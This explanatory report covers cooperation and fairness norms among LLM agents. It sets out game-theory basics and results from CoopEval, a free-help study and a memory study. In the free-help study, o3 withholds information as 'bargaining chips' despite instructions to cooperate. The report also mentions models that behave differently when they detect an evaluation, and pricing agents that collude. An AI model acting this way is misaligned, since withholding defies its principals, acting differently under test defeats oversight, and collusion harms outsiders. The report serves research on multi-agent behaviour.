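# Cooperation and fairness norms among AI agents under oversight

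## The games used to study cooperation and fairness

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to follow instructions and write replies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out using the agent's tools, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. It grades systems on autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, so a Go-playing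 program and a driverless taxi can both count as agents with different profiles.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still get in each other's way, because their principals want different things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, leaving its user to choose later and cancel the rest. That suits the user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can find a table.

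Agents can overuse a shared resource even when they all work for the same principal. Reid and colleagues imagine an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates a similar case in which five service agents share a server that cuts every agent's allocation once their combined requests pass a threshold. In both cases the agents belong to one system, but each has its own task, which gives it no reason to use less.

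It is less clear how common this is in practice. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except in coding tools that give parts of a job to agents working in parallel. Their agents were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

### The basic games

The restaurant and the credit pool are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Economists study such situations through games, which specify the players, the actions each can take and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions.

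The prisoner's dilemma has two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of cooperation tests for LLMs, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Two players who each try to maximize their own payoff will therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried a game of this form on two colleagues in early 1950; the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

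In the donation game, only the donor makes a decision, which is whether to pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when both players decide at the same time whether to donate to each other. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, each payoff is 1 less than in the table. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses the one-way version to study indirect reciprocity, which means helping or refusing a party because of how it treated others.

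A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025) and divides the result equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Free-riding means taking a share of what others provide while contributing little or nothing.

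In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of adding to one. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), ten players can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever is left is tripled and shared equally. Each player ends with 10 units if everyone takes the maximum and 30 if everyone takes nothing.

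In other designs, overusing the shared resource does less abrupt or more lasting damage. In the four-player version from *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), self-interested players take about 18.4 tokens each, when about 11.5 would be best for the group. This overuses the resource without exhausting it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stock that partly regrows between rounds but never recovers once it reaches zero.

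The ultimatum and dictator games are about dividing a sum. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran the game as an experiment in 1982. In theory, the responder accepts any positive offer because something is better than nothing, a prediction that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) restates.

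The dictator game removes the veto, so one player decides and the other receives whatever is left. Comparing the two games helps explain why proposers in the ultimatum game make generous offers. They may dislike unequal outcomes (economists include this in payoffs as inequality aversion) or may simply expect a low offer to be rejected, and the second reason does not apply to dictators.

### A public goods game with numbers

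Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, use a public goods game small enough to work through by hand. Five agents receive 20 tokens each, and the organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6. An agent's payoff is

(20 − its own contribution) + 1.6 × (all contributions) ÷ 5.

If all five contribute everything, the pool of 100 grows to 160 and each agent receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 20. If four contribute everything and one keeps its tokens, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and pays 25.6 to each agent, so the free-rider finishes with 45.6 and the others with 25.6.

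The reason is in the return on a single token. It becomes 1.6 tokens in the pool, of which 0.32 comes back to the giver and 1.28 goes to the other four. The giver is 0.68 worse off and the group as a whole is 0.6 better off. Over 20 tokens the giver's loss comes to 13.6, and it is the same whatever the others do:

| Other agents contributing all 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing nothing |
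|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.0 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| 0 | 6.4 | 20.0 |

Partial cooperation can also leave the cooperators worse off than no cooperation. When three of the five players contribute, each contributor ends with 19.2, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Contributors end with more than 20 only when at least four players contribute.

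The multiplier must lie between 1 and 5 for this to hold. Below 1, contributing would waste tokens. Above 5, each token contributed would return more than one token to the contributor, so a purely selfish agent would contribute everything.

### Equilibrium and norm

Game theorists call an action dominant when it is the best choice whatever the other players do. Keeping all 20 tokens is dominant in the example. A more general concept is the Nash equilibrium, usually just called an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Five free-riders are in equilibrium, because any one that switched to contributing everything would drop from 20 tokens to 6.4. If all five contribute everything, each receives 32 but could get 45.6 by keeping its tokens, so full contribution is not an equilibrium.

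An equilibrium under this definition need not be good for the players, and a game may have several. Kumar and colleagues also use a "weakest-link" game, in which each player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone picked, minus its own effort. Everyone picking 0 and everyone picking 10 are both equilibria, because no player can earn more by changing its effort alone. Each player earns 0 in the first and 10 in the second. Which equilibrium a group reaches depends on what its members expect each other to pick.

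A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that members of a group follow, expect of each other and may enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* entry emphasises enforcement, and describes social sanctions that uphold rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden. The philosophical work in the encyclopedia's *Social Norms* entry puts more weight on expectations, and treats a norm as an equilibrium that persists because people expect it to.

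The two descriptions fit together in the five-agent game. Counting only the game's token payoffs, "everyone contributes 20" is not an equilibrium, because a lone free-rider ends with 45.6 tokens instead of 32. Suppose that members who keep the rule also fine anyone who breaks it a total of 14 tokens, at no cost to themselves. The free-rider then ends with 31.6, slightly less than it would get by contributing. The group now has at least two equilibria, one in which everyone contributes and is ready to fine free-riders, and one in which nobody does either. An agent therefore has reason to keep the rule only if it expects the rule to hold.

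The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri includes this conditionality in her definition of a norm. According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she holds that people prefer to follow a norm provided that they have empirical expectations about what others will do and normative expectations about what others think one ought to do.

LLM players can behave alike without following a norm. Five copies of one model might all contribute half their tokens simply because they share the same training. To call this regularity a norm, we would want evidence that the copies would stop contributing if they learned that others did not, or that they would react to an agent that broke the pattern.

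### Cooperation, fairness and obedience

Cooperation, fairness and obedience are easy to confuse. Cooperation raises a group's total payoff. Fairness concerns how the members divide it. Obedience means doing what an overseer instructs, whatever the effect on the total or its division.

Suppose agents A and B hold 10 tokens each. A joint project returns 1.5 tokens for each token invested, and the agents may divide the proceeds however they agree. Their overseer has told them not to invest in the project and to move 5 of B's tokens to A.

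| What the agents do | A ends with | B ends with | Total | Property present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | 15 | 5 | 20 | Obedience |
| Ignore it and keep their own tokens | 10 | 10 | 20 | Fairness |
| Ignore it, invest everything, give A the larger share | 19 | 11 | 30 | Cooperation |

"Fairness" here means an equal split, which is the easiest standard to measure but not the only one. If A's task needed more tokens than B's, the overseer's transfer might be fair by the standard of need. The "total" covers only the players. When competing sellers' pricing agents cooperate to keep prices high, for example, they raise their own total while customers pay more. This is collusion, meaning cooperation that harms principals or outsiders.

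In many experiments, the three properties occur together. If an overseer tells the five agents in the public goods game to contribute everything and they do, each ends with 32. The total is at its maximum, the division is equal and the agents have followed orders. But the equal division comes from the game's rules, which split the pool evenly, and an experimenter cannot tell from the contributions alone whether the agents would have given anything without the order. To find out, the experimenter would have to change the instruction or remove the overseer while keeping the payoffs the same.

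### From games to deployed agents

Games are useful mainly because they give researchers control. A researcher knows the payoff of each choice, the equilibrium and the best outcome for the group, and can change one rule at a time. Games are also cheap to run, and Kumar and colleagues propose using them to screen models before those models join teams that share a budget.

An agent's choices are harder to interpret. Standard theory assumes that the payoffs capture everything a player cares about. Tewolde and colleagues make this assumption reasonable by instructing each model to maximise its own points, but a model that defects is then following its instructions. Without that instruction, a contribution might reflect concern for the group, a guess about what the experimenter wants, or familiarity with the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is over-represented in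 models' training text.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reviews research showing that an LLM may change its strategy when the story around a game changes, even if the payoffs stay the same. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) raises a related concern about simulated markets, where the test environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's general disposition, and testing several differently worded versions of a game is more informative than repeating one version many times.

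Researchers who run experiments on people have long worried that behavior in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary life, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) acknowledges this concern about its own dictator and ultimatum games. Experiments on LLMs have a further problem, because some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A public goods game with tokens and numbered rounds looks very much like a test, so these models may not play it the way they would act in real use.

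Deployed agents seldom receive a payoff table. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent given a task may overlook a shared budget unless its instructions mention it. A game that spells out the dilemma therefore cannot show whether an agent would notice one while working. Most games also keep the same players until play ends, whereas an operator can copy a deployed agent, wipe its memory or rename it between interactions, and its partners may have no way of knowing.

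## How often AI agents cooperate, with and without supporting rules

Models released in 2025 and 2026 almost never cooperate when told to maximise their own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Changing the rules around the game can make cooperation worthwhile, and some rules do this much better than others. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, compares them most directly by testing the same models in the same four games under several sets of rules. Earlier experiments had mostly tested a single rule in one or two games.

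### The CoopEval experiments

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the rest from 2025.

Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, and a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. The other two require more steps of reasoning.

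In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. If they differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, they get 5 points each. But naming 4 against a 5 earns 6 points, and naming 3 against a 4 earns 5, so players who keep reasoning this way both end up naming 2.

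In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second, without seeing that choice, decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10 points. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. A first player who expects this does not invest, and each player then gets 4.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times in each game, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the prompt, they told each agent to maximise its own total points and called the actions "A0" and "A1" to discourage textbook answers. The labels hid the game poorly, since in one printed answer Gemini 3 Flash identifies it as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

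The agents played each game as it stands and then with one of four additions, which the researchers call cooperation mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. The prompt gives an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see a record of the new partner's recent games. Richer records also cover the games of that partner's earlier partners.
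- Mediation: players can hand their move to a third party that follows a published plan.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

To average across games, the researchers rescaled the payoffs so that players earn 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The scale measures earnings, not the share of cooperative choices, so a single model can score above 1 by taking advantage of its partners, or below 0 if they take advantage of it.

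The last column below gives the averages that Tewolde and colleagues report. The other columns show their average payoffs for each game, rescaled in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
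| Reputation, richer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

### Without a mechanism

With no mechanism in place, every model except GPT-4o defected consistently, usually 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time. Much of the 0.07 therefore comes from GPT-4o, which scored −0.13 while all its partners scored above zero.

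GPT-4o's cooperation is not good evidence of goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which the model identified one action as best whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Newer models show the same baseline. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The study appeared in August 2026, so neither set of results covers models released since.

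Earlier studies had found that reasoning models in particular tend to free-ride, but in CoopEval's baseline the small Qwen model and the non-reasoning version of Gemini defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, which would blur the difference. The baseline results don't quite match the researchers' plain-language summary, in which they write that smarter models tend to behave more selfishly.

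### Where repetition and reputation fell short

Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had seen another player defect. Retaliation is also imprecise with three players, because an agent that stops contributing in response to one free-rider also hurts the remaining contributor.

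Reputation did worst, and the agents did not seem to be protecting their reputations for future gains. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the average payoff rose from 1.32 to 1.54 as the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, even though a shorter future should have made a good record less valuable. More detailed records lowered the score further, although in theory they help an agent tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

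### How a mediator makes cooperation pay

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, and all players can read its plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a plan that works is for the mediator to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.

Each player now has three options instead of two. These are player A's payoffs:

| A's choice | B delegates | B defects | B cooperates |
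|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns more when B delegates too. In the original game, a player who cooperates risks getting 0. A player who delegates avoids that risk because the mediator defects if the other player stays out. Without this second part of the plan, the mediator would cooperate even for a lone delegator, and B would again be tempted to defect, since B could stay out and collect 3 points.

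Delegating has to be voluntary for this to count as a solution among self-interested players. But as the table shows, if A is sure that B will defect, A gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects. Two players who expect each other to defect therefore have no incentive to use the mediator.

The agents in CoopEval had to design their own mediators. Each agent proposed a plan, then each voted for every plan it approved of. The plan with the most votes won, with ties settled at random, and the agents then decided whether to delegate.

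Most of the proposed mediators made universal delegation an equilibrium. The rate was 80–89% in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and lower in the other two games. The bigger problem was that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

### How a contract makes cooperation pay

A contract leaves the players' moves in their own hands and changes what those moves are worth. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5 points. The prisoner's dilemma then has these payoffs, with A's listed first:

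| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A lone defector would have earned 3 but hands over 1.5, which goes to the player who would have earned 0. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns each player half a point more than defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect, because 1 point is what a player gains by defecting in the original game. (The figure of 1.5 is only an illustration. CoopEval required whole numbers, so the smallest payment that strictly favours cooperation there is 2.)

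The contract takes effect only if both players sign it, so a player has reason to sign only if they expect the other to sign too. If both sign, they cooperate and each get 2 points instead of 1.

Once in force, this contract makes cooperating strictly better for a player even if it expects the other to defect, whereas the mediator does not. This may be part of why contracts did better in CoopEval, especially in the public goods game. In that game, 94% of the contracts that agents proposed made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Agents also signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator.

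Contracts have more requirements, however. Something has to collect the payments, which the game software did automatically in CoopEval, and the payments have to be worth something to the recipient. Tewolde and colleagues note that this second condition often fails outside games, for example when one party owns an item that would be worth much less to the other.

A contract can also raise the group's total points while dividing them unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player earns when everyone cooperates fully. Both averages varied a lot between runs. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

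### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four kinds of mechanism. It applies to any game with an equilibrium and another outcome that every player would prefer, such as mutual defection and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With a mediator or contracts, the players can reach the payoffs of the preferred outcome in equilibrium. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with the richer records, if another round is likely enough.

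The proof uses the same strategy each time. Everyone follows the cooperative plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the original, worse equilibrium. With a mediator or a contract, departing includes backing a different proposal or refusing to take part. Players can see that they would lose more than they gain by departing, so nobody does.

This threat deters players only if they would be willing to carry it out. The theorem therefore uses subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. It requires every player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game, including points that play would normally never reach. Going back to the worse equilibrium meets this standard because no player can gain by deviating from it alone.

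With simple reputation records, the researchers can prove only the weaker Nash result. An agent that sees only its partner's defections cannot tell whether they were punishments, so the threats of punishment that sustain cooperation may not be credible. The researchers also prove only the weaker result for versions that show a limited history, including the repetition and reputation games the models played.

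The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that players will cooperate. Under every mechanism, it is also an equilibrium for all players to defect and refuse any contract offered. The players still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium, as in the weakest-link game described earlier.

The models scored between 0.23 and 0.80, though the theory gives little reason to expect such large differences between the mechanisms. The gap must come from how well the agents find the cooperative equilibrium and whether they expect the others to find it too. Mediators and contracts probably help here because the agents vote on an explicit plan first, whereas under repetition and reputation each agent has to guess the plan from a few rounds of moves.

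### When better-earning models spread

The averages so far assume that all six models are equally common. In practice, people may drop models that earn little and switch to ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. Every model starts with an equal share of the population. At each step, models that earn more than average gain share and models that earn less lose it. After 1,000 steps, the researchers measured the average payoff again:

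| Mechanism | Equal shares | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(The researchers could not run this for reputation, because partners change every round and no fixed match-up has a payoff of its own.)

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removes it. GPT-4o earns less than the models that defect against it, so its share of the population shrinks, and the other models then lose the only partner they could exploit.

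With a mechanism in place, models that fail to cooperate earn less. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points in the prisoner's dilemma and Claude averaged 2.08. When its partner delegates to the mediator, an agent gets 2 points if it also delegates, 1 if it defects on its own, and 0 if it cooperates on its own. As agents that don't delegate become rare, the rest meet more partners that do.

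In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen initially earned the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but ended up second from the bottom after the other models' shares had shifted.

These near-perfect scores come from a limited test. The models did not learn during the simulation, which only reweighted payoffs from games they had already played. Selection also depended only on earnings, whereas real users care about price, speed and much else. All the entrants were general-purpose models, so Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would work with agents built or trained for a specific purpose, such as exploiting those mechanisms.

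### Telling agents how alike they are

AI agents may have another way to cooperate that people rarely have, because two agents can run on the same model. If they reason alike, each might treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

Suppose both players plan to defect, and A considers cooperating instead. A believes B will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise defect. A then expects 2*b* points from cooperating and 1 point from defecting, so cooperating is better when *b* is greater than one half. Kundu and colleagues generalize this reasoning into an equilibrium concept, which reduces to the Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0. If the players are exact copies, *b* is 1 and they must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

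Philosophers who favor evidential decision theory accept this reasoning, but those who favor causal decision theory reject it because A's choice does not cause B's, and A earns more by defecting whatever B does.

Models also respond differently to being told how similar they are to the other player. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models similarity figures from 0% to 100%. Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

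The researchers then replaced the invented figures with scores based on how similarly two models had answered existing tests. Cooperation depended heavily on the test and the scoring method. Average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.02, barely better than universal defection, to 1.80.

Kundu and colleagues place the best versions near the top of the CoopEval ranking, but this placement appears too favorable because they compare prisoner's dilemma results with averages over all four CoopEval games. On the prisoner's dilemma alone, the best version scores 0.80 on the CoopEval scale, slightly above repetition (0.77) and below mediation (0.83) and contracts (0.84).

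A more serious problem is that the similarity figure affected whether Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when it supposedly came from dice rolls or coin tosses. An agent could exploit these models just by claiming to be similar to them.

### When helping costs nothing

In all these games, an agent that cooperates gives up some of its own payoff. People often cooperate without giving anything up, for example by forwarding a document to a colleague who needs it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents would at least help when they lost nothing by it.

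The experiment simulated a company with ten agents, all running on the same model, over 20 rounds. The agents started with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four specific pieces. A public directory listed who held what. An agent could request any piece and send any piece it held, without limit or charge, and it kept its own copy of whatever it sent. An agent earned $10,000 for completing a task but nothing for sending information.

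Every agent had instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. The best policy is simple. Each agent asks for what it needs, sends what others ask for, and submits each task when it is ready. A script that did this completed 204 tasks.

To find out why models fell short of this, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, software answered all requests truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The researchers also searched the agents' "private thoughts", notes explaining their plans, for language about withholding information or using it as leverage.

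The task columns show the share of the scripted program's output, and the last column shows the share of notes with such language:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
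| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

These models all date from 2025, and most are older than those in CoopEval.

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It could do the work, since it reached 95% when the software answered its requests, but it reached only 15% when the agents themselves had to answer. In its notes, o3 described pieces of information as bargaining chips and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. Bargaining makes little sense here, because information is useful for bargaining only if other agents refuse to share without getting something in return, and all ten had instructions to cooperate.

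Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini and GPT-5-mini in the same group as o3, but this is less convincing for o3-mini. It did much worse when the software sent the requests than when it had to send them itself, although automatic requests should only have made its job easier. It also wrote almost nothing about withholding, even though it completed just 27 tasks on average in the runs the notes came from. It may have lost track because there were so many requests.

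Across all eight models, the researchers found no significant correlation between general capability and tasks completed, although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less, and o3 did do worse than the weaker o3-mini. With only eight models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction.

### Self-interest, incompetence or the instruction?

Some of the failures in both studies come from incompetence. GPT-4.1-mini completed few tasks even when the software answered every request. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at making requests. In CoopEval, GPT-4o lost points by choosing at random and by not delegating. Better models would probably fix most of these failures, and simulating the spread of models that earn more has a similar effect.

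Self-interest is harder to establish as a motive because the agents were instructed to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was among the most common, including when the agents cooperated under a mechanism. Concern about inequality or social norms almost never appeared.

Agents in the free-help study had the opposite instruction, to maximise the group's earnings, so their withholding is harder to explain as obedience. Self-interest alone does not explain it either, because a selfish agent would have had no reason to prefer withholding to sending. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, the number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100. This suggests that o3's own earnings influenced its choices despite the instruction, although the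 bonus may also have signalled that sharing was the right thing to do.

Clearer instructions also helped. When the researchers spelled out the best policy in three short steps, o3's output rose by 83% and GPT-5-mini's doubled. GPT-5-mini gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus, which suggests that unwillingness to share was not its main problem. The instruction to "maximise overall revenue" may have been part of the problem, because agents had to work out what it meant for each request.

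Other parts of the prompt could easily make the task look like a competition. Every agent saw a board listing each agent's revenue, with its own entry marked, and a note that agents could alter the information they sent. In a further test, Yadav and colleagues hid the board, the public system messages and the agents' memory of their own notes. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3's by 22%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Because all three items were hidden at once, the test does not isolate the board's effect.

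The layout of an instruction can matter more than the payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of identical agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Every agent was described to itself as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of this description varied, between prose, a bulleted list and a table. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given prose. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

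The model, the goal and the payoffs were the same throughout, so neither selfishness nor lack of skill explains a difference that large. Ye and colleagues also found that describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation.

This affects how reliable the CoopEval numbers are. The baseline seems reliable for the situation it covers, because many models from different companies defected, and defecting is the right answer to the question they received. The scores under repetition are less certain, because Ye and colleagues found the large shifts in repeated play and CoopEval used one style of prompt throughout. Neither study of the one-shot games shows what these models would do with a goal such as "get this done for your team", which is closer to what a deployed agent receives.

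## Repeated play, memory and communication

Letting the same players meet again raised cooperation in CoopEval. Repeated meetings allow direct reciprocity, which means helping or refusing a partner because of what that partner did to you. A player who defects may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Whether that loss is enough to deter defection depends on how likely the players are to meet again.

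### How likely another round has to be

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and each round has a probability *p* of leading to another. Each player follows a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round.

If both players keep cooperating, each earns 2 points per round. The second round happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected total is

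2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − *p*).

A player who defects now earns 3 points in this round. The partner then defects for good, and the best reply is to defect too, which earns 1 point per round:

3 + *p* + *p*² + … = 3 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *p*) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*p*, so *p* must be at least one half.

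| Chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 |
| 99% | 200 | 102 |

The same reasoning gives the minimum probability of another round needed to sustain cooperation in other games. It equals a player's gain from defecting once, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. For CoopEval's other games, this threshold is 50% for public goods, 25% for the traveler's dilemma and 62.5% for the trust game. CoopEval used a probability of 80%, so a low chance of further rounds cannot explain why repetition worked poorly in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

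The argument fails if the players know which round is last. Suppose both know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in round ten can affect a later round, so both defect. Their choices in round nine then cannot change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is why Tewolde and colleagues decided at random after each round whether play would continue.

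### When agents remember more

Reciprocity can work with a memory of only one round. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. With these payoffs, it has the same threshold of one half.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that showing LLM agents more history than that can make them cooperate much less. They tested seven open-weight models in the same four types of game as CoopEval, with two or three copies of one model playing together for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told the agents to aim for the highest long-term total and gave a 99% chance of another round. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80.

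With no history, agents cannot reciprocate, and cooperation was mostly low. In the prisoner's dilemma, one visible round was enough to bring every model to at least 99% cooperation. Beyond two rounds, the results diverged:

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 50% | 23% | 4% |
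| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 89% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 51% | 47% | 33% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 38% | 40% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama-3.3-70B's rate stayed at or very near 100% in three of the four games, however long its history was, but collapsed in the trust game. No model's rate stayed high in all four.

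Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. This count is somewhat generous because it includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation was low throughout and fell by only three percentage points.

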